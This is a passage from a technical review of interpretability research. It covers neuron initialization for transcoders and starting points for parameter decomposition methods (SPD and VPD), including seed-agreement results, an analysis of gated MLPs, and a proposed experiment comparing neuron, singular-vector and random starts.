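Still, many neurons that started with a feature did not have a neuron feature at the end. About 86% of the neurons would have started with at least one feature if the transcoder had 262,144 features, a typical width for a model of this size, and drew its starting directions independently. Only 44% had a neuron feature at the end. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that some features kept an encoder close to a neuron but never learned that neuron's output vector.

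The router may be one reason. It selects 8 of 256 routed experts for each token, and a neuron in a routed expert contributes to the output only when that expert is selected. A transcoder feature with the same encoder can fire on any token, including many for which the neuron's expert is not selected. On those tokens, the output that the feature has to predict does not include the neuron's output vector.

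Shabalin and Piotrowski don't report reconstruction error or KL divergence for this comparison. They advise against transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as the layer has neurons, which in practice rules out most transcoders for mixture-of-experts models. So neuron initialization adds the most new neurons in a setting where they would rather study the neurons directly.

### Reproducibility remains untested

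In the comparison of starting points, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the overlap between the set of neuron features and the set of features that recur with another random seed. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. This doesn't measure cross-seed stability, even though it involves random seeds. The index fell as dictionaries grew wider.

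The index can rise even when stability falls. Suppose a transcoder has 14,000 neuron features and 20,000 recurring features, with 12,000 in both sets. The index is 12,000/22,000, or about 0.55. If 6,000 of the recurring features that aren't neuron features stop recurring, the index rises to 12,000/16,000, or 0.75.

Counting the recurring features directly would be better, but the matching rule would favor neuron initialization. A feature counts as recurring if the average of its encoder and decoder similarities is above 0.7. With 262,144 features, almost every feature in one run has several counterparts in the other that started from the same neuron, with an initial encoder similarity of about 0.99. If training didn't move the encoders, a decoder similarity of only 0.41 would be enough for a match. The shared-start objection to SAE-MD therefore applies to the encoders here too, even though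 each run draws its neurons at random.

Comparing only the decoders would avoid the most direct form of this problem, since they all start at zero. It would also help to count the recurring features that don't match any neuron, because the initialization doesn't supply them. The JumpReLU runs would be good for this, since random starts produced at least 54,000 such features there.

A lower count of dead features can't replace this measurement, because Lim and colleagues found that most of the live features in their k = 256 SAEs were also unstable.

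No other group appears to have repeated the experiments on neuron initialization. OpenMOSS recommends copying MLP weights into the decoder instead of the encoder, but gives no measurements. In the original study, neuron initialization increased the share of neuron features in both models, in both codebases and at every width and sparsity tested. This is the least surprising of the results, because an encoder that starts at a neuron already meets half of the definition of a neuron feature.

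A replication would take fairly little compute, since most of the single-layer TopK runs took about three hours on one Nvidia H200 GPU. It would be most useful in early layers, which the comparison didn't cover and where single neurons are worse at capturing specific concepts.

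## Do parameter decompositions gain from starting at the original weights?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of starting points for parameter decomposition, so it is unknown whether starting from the original weights helps. There is less reason to expect a large gain than with transcoders, because a parameter decomposition's subcomponents have to add up to the original weights, which therefore shape training from any starting point. An ordinary transcoder's training objective doesn't include the MLP's weights, so the initialization is the only place to use them directly. Goodfire, an interpretability company that develops parameter decomposition, describes dictionary methods as treating each layer's parameters as a black box.

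### From APD to VPD

The earliest of these methods, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), splits a network into components that are each as large as the network itself. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate each component's importance, keeps the k most important, and trains them to reproduce the network's output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reports that APD needs a lot of memory, works only for a narrow range of k, and relies on gradients, which are often a poor guide to importance.

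Their own method, SPD, replaced the network-sized components with rank-one subcomponents of each weight matrix:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Subcomponent c reads the direction V_c and writes the direction U_c. For each input, a small network predicts the subcomponent's causal importance g, a number between 0 and 1. At 0, removing the subcomponent should make no difference to the output, and at 1 it has to stay. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

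m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. With g = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the mask is 0.6. With g = 1, the mask is always 1. The masked network has to give the same output as the original, while a penalty pushes every g toward zero. The importance of a subcomponent therefore stays high only on inputs where removing it would do damage.

Random masks rarely hit the most harmful combinations. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a second optimizer that searches for the masks that change the output most. They call the result adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), and it is the method they used on their 67-million-parameter language model. VPD also keeps track of a remainder for each matrix:

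Δ = W − Σ U_c V_cᵀ

The subcomponents and the remainder add up to exactly W, even before training. But the remainder has a causal importance of zero by definition, so the masks can remove it at any time. Training therefore has to move everything the model needs out of the remainder and into the subcomponents.

Training without a weight-based start gave a next-token loss of 2.72 with all subcomponents in place and the remainders removed, compared with 2.71 for the original model. A better start could hardly improve that figure. Robustness to harmful masks has more room for improvement. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for such masks and 40 after 320 steps, compared with about 67 when all of the model's weight matrices are set to zero.

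### How SPD and VPD initialize their subcomponents

The published pseudocode for SPD includes a step that initializes the subcomponents but gives no formula for it. VPD adds a 400-step warmup before the 400,000 steps of main training. The warmup changes only the subcomponents, and its only goal is to make the remainder small. Its learning rate is 20 times the initial rate of the main training.

The warmup is in effect a mild form of weight-based initialization. In plain gradient descent, each step moves U_c in the direction ΔV_c, the output of the remaining weights when their input is V_c. (VPD uses a variant of Adam, which rescales these steps.) The write vectors U_c therefore take on information from the weights almost immediately, but that information depends on reading directions V_c that started out arbitrary. Bushnaq and colleagues credit one team member with experiments on whether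 the warmup is useful, but report no results from them.

Their comparison of seeds suggests that the starting vectors are random. Before training, the average similarity between a vector in one run and its nearest counterpart in another was 0.13. This is about the similarity you would expect between a random vector in 768 dimensions and the nearest of a few thousand others. If both runs had started from the model's neurons, the similarity would have been close to 1.

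The only hint that the starting point matters comes from SPD's toy models. In networks that spread a computation over two or three MLP layers, the results depended on the random seed. Bushnaq and colleagues suggested unfavorable random initialization as a possible cause and left the question to future work.

### Agreement between seeds

Different decompositions can add up to the same weights. The two-by-two identity matrix, for example, is the sum of the outer products of (1, 0) and (0, 1) with themselves, and also half the sum of the outer products of (1, 1) and (1, −1) with themselves. More generally, UVᵀ equals (UR)(R⁻¹Vᵀ) for every invertible matrix R, so the choice among decompositions has to come from the penalty on causal importance.

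Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with five seeds to see how much the results differ. For each vector in one run, they found the highest cosine similarity with any vector in another run, and averaged these values. They did the same for ordinary transcoders and cross-layer transcoders with about 4,000 features. This measure has no threshold, so the results aren't comparable with the shares of matching features reported for SAEs.

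| What they compared | Average highest similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD, write vectors U | 0.48 |
| VPD, read vectors V | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD, clusters of subcomponents | 0.32 |
| Transcoders trained on layer outputs | 0.81 |
| Transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on layer outputs | 0.61 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.35 |

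The similarity of two whole subcomponents is the product of the similarities of their read and write vectors, so it is lower than the similarity of the vectors themselves. A score of 0.28 corresponds to a similarity of about 0.53 for each vector. The score was 0.01 before training, so the runs learned some of the same structure from different starts.

Still, transcoders trained on layer outputs agreed much more, even though nothing ties them to the weights. The training objective seems to explain much of the gap, because transcoders trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, did no better than VPD. Unused subcomponents, which make up about three quarters of the total, may also lower the VPD averages. Bushnaq and colleagues don't say whether they excluded these.

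Some disagreement between runs may be harmless. One of SPD's toy models has an output matrix that the network needs as a whole on every input. SPD split it into 50 subcomponents that were always important together, and their individual directions were arbitrary. Grouping such subcomponents should remove this kind of disagreement, but in the language model it raised the similarity only from 0.28 to 0.32. Bushnaq and colleagues say they didn't tune the grouping method carefully. They also suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and consider faithfulness more important than agreement between seeds.

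### Unused subcomponents are mostly harmless

Each layer of the language model had 9,728 subcomponents available. Bushnaq and colleagues count a subcomponent as alive if its average causal importance is above one in a million.

| Layer | Alive | Needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 9,972 of 38,912 | 205.0 |

The unused subcomponents appear to be surplus, whereas this many dead features in an SAE would be a sign of failed training. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents, and about 6,500 to 7,000 were alive each time. (This count is lower because here a subcomponent counts as alive only if it is active at least once per million tokens.) Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same. In transcoders, by contrast, the number of live features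 grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

The masks also help unused subcomponents recover. Unlike a dead SAE feature, a subcomponent with a causal importance of zero still affects the output and keeps learning, because its random mask is almost never exactly zero. The clearest benefit of neuron initialization in sparse transcoders was fewer dead units, which would matter little here.

### Three ways to start from the weights

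A decomposition can start with subcomponents that already add up to the original matrix, and there are many ways to do it. If the vectors q_i are perpendicular, have length 1 and span the matrix's output space, then

W = Σ q_i (Wᵀq_i)ᵀ

For an MLP's input matrix, the output space has one dimension per neuron. If each q_i stands for a single neuron, each subcomponent holds that neuron's input weights. If the q_i are the matrix's left singular vectors, the formula gives its singular value decomposition. If the q_i are random directions, each subcomponent is an arbitrary mixture of neurons. The sum is exact in all three cases.

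Outside interpretability, Khodak, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2021), in *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers*, studied using singular vectors to initialize networks whose layers are products of smaller matrices. They wanted these networks to train as much like ordinary ones as possible, so their work doesn't show whether singular vectors lead to parts that people can understand.

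The neuron start has one clear advantage for MLP layers because the subcomponents of inactive neurons are nearly removable from the beginning, as VPD requires. Suppose a GELU neuron's input is −5, so its output is almost zero. Removing its subcomponent changes the input to 0, and the output is again zero. With partial masks, the output never goes below about −0.17. Many of these small errors could still add up under the masks found by the search for harmful ones.

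SPD's toy models show that the value of starting at the original weights depends on the network. One model stores five features in two dimensions, and the correct parts are the five columns of its weight matrix. SPD found them from a random start with 20 subcomponents, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. Copying the columns would have given the correct parts before training began. Another model computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons. SPD found 100 subcomponents in its input matrix, one for each function and each spread over many neurons. Starting with one subcomponent per neuron would have given half as many as needed, each mixing several functions.

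Copying rows seems to suit attention layers poorly. In layer 1 of the language model, the query matrix has 768 rows, each belonging to one attention head. After training, only 15 of its subcomponents were alive, and most subcomponents of the query and key matrices spread over several heads. Training from copied rows would have to merge hundreds of parts into a few. VPD also gave the query matrix only 512 subcomponents, too few to hold all its rows. Singular vectors suit this case better, because the top 512 give the closest rank-512 approximation of the matrix.

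### Dar's argument about gated MLPs

Dar argues that the gated MLPs of recent language models already have the form of a parameter decomposition, so SPD's training could continue from the original weights.

The algebra is short. Let a_i be what neuron i reads through W_gate, b_i what it reads through W_up, and v_i its output vector. The SwiGLU layers of the Llama models use the activation function SiLU(a) = a · s(a), where s(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) is the sigmoid function, which lies between 0 and 1. The layer therefore computes

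S(x) = Σ s(a_i) · a_i b_i v_i

Without the sigmoid, it would be a bilinear layer:

B(x) = Σ a_i b_i v_i

Each term of B multiplies two linear functions of the input and writes the product in one direction, making it the three-way counterpart of a rank-one matrix. S contains the same terms, each scaled by an input-dependent factor between 0 and 1, much like SPD's masked subcomponents. When every factor is 1, the terms sum to exactly B. In this sense, a SwiGLU layer is a gated decomposition of a bilinear layer. Dar proposes initializing SPD from the layer's weights, after widening the layer with Expansion Initialization if necessary.

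The derivation is correct, but the sigmoid is a poor substitute for causal importance. It equals 0.5 when a_i is zero and falls below 0.01 only when a_i is below about −4.6. In the VPD decomposition, only about 2% of the live subcomponents are important on a typical token. Dar expects training to make the gates sparser, so the mismatch only means that the starting point is far from the goal.

A more serious problem is that the gates fail SPD's central test, which is that any mask between a component's causal importance and 1 should leave the layer's output nearly unchanged. For example, a neuron with a = −2 and b = 3 has a sigmoid of 0.12, so it contributes −0.72 times its output vector. If 0.12 were its causal importance, a mask of 1 should make little difference, but it changes the contribution to −6 times the output vector, which is more than eight times as large. The sigmoid is part of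 what the layer computes, so it doesn't measure what the layer can do without.

This also means that the decomposition has a different target. SPD explains the network's own matrices, while Dar's version would explain a bilinear layer that the model never runs. The two layers have an exact relationship. Replacing x with −x flips the sign of both readings, which leaves their product unchanged, and s(a) + s(−a) = 1. Therefore

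B(x) = S(x) + S(−x)

So the bilinear layer's output at x depends partly on what the real layer would output at −x, an input that may never occur. Dar leaves open whether the change of target fits the framework. Dar also notes that whether the parts add up to the whole depends on how one writes the weights.

The same algebra works for simpler layers. A ReLU neuron multiplies its input by 1 if the input is positive and by 0 otherwise, so a plain ReLU MLP without biases is a gated decomposition of the linear map W_out W_in, and its gates do reach zero. This is true even if the weights are random, so having this form is no evidence that neurons are the right parts, or even close to them.

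This proposal is untested, like Dar's others, and so is the hope that it would help SPD scale to larger models. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed doesn't provide even indirect evidence, because its MLP layers use GELU and aren't gated.

### An experiment to compare starting points

The VPD language model would be convenient for testing the three exact starts against the published recipe of a random start plus warmup. Each MLP input matrix has 3,072 neurons and 3,072 subcomponents, so every neuron would get exactly one subcomponent. The singular value decomposition needs only 768, and the rest could start at small random values. The random q_i would be the control. Both they and the neuron start add up to the same matrix, so if the neuron start did better than the random mixtures, the neurons themselves would be responsible.

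Two details could spoil the comparison. The network that predicts causal importance starts untrained, so its first masks would be wrong for any set of subcomponents and could push a good start away from its initial position. Training this network alone first, with the subcomponents fixed, would reduce the problem. The neuron start would also leave no spare subcomponents in the input matrices for splitting neurons that do several unrelated things. Such splits lower one of VPD's penalties, which grows as n · log₂(1 + n) for a subcomponent that is important on n tokens. The penalty is about 9,970 for one subcomponent with n = 1,000, but about 8,970 in total for two with n = 500. The neuron start would need more subcomponents to make these splits, and every other start should then get the same number.

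Bushnaq and colleagues recommend judging a decomposition by its robustness to harmful masks and the number of subcomponents it needs per token. The strength of the importance penalty trades one off against the other and is hard to tune, so each initialization should be run with several penalty strengths. Measuring the training time needed to reach a given result would show whether an initialization merely speeds up training.

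As with SAE-MD, agreement between runs is informative only if they start from different places. If a run started from neurons and a run started from singular vectors had a whole-subcomponent similarity well above the 0.28 found between random starts, that would be good evidence that the model, rather than the starting point, determines the subcomponents. If the two runs found different subcomponents that were equally robust and sparse, that would support the suspicion that many decompositions are equally faithful.

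A first test on SPD's two- and three-layer toy models would take less compute. Their correct parts are known, and random starts sometimes fail to find them, so researchers could count how often each start succeeds. The two-layer model would be a hard case for the neuron start, because it has 25 neurons per layer and 100 functions to separate.
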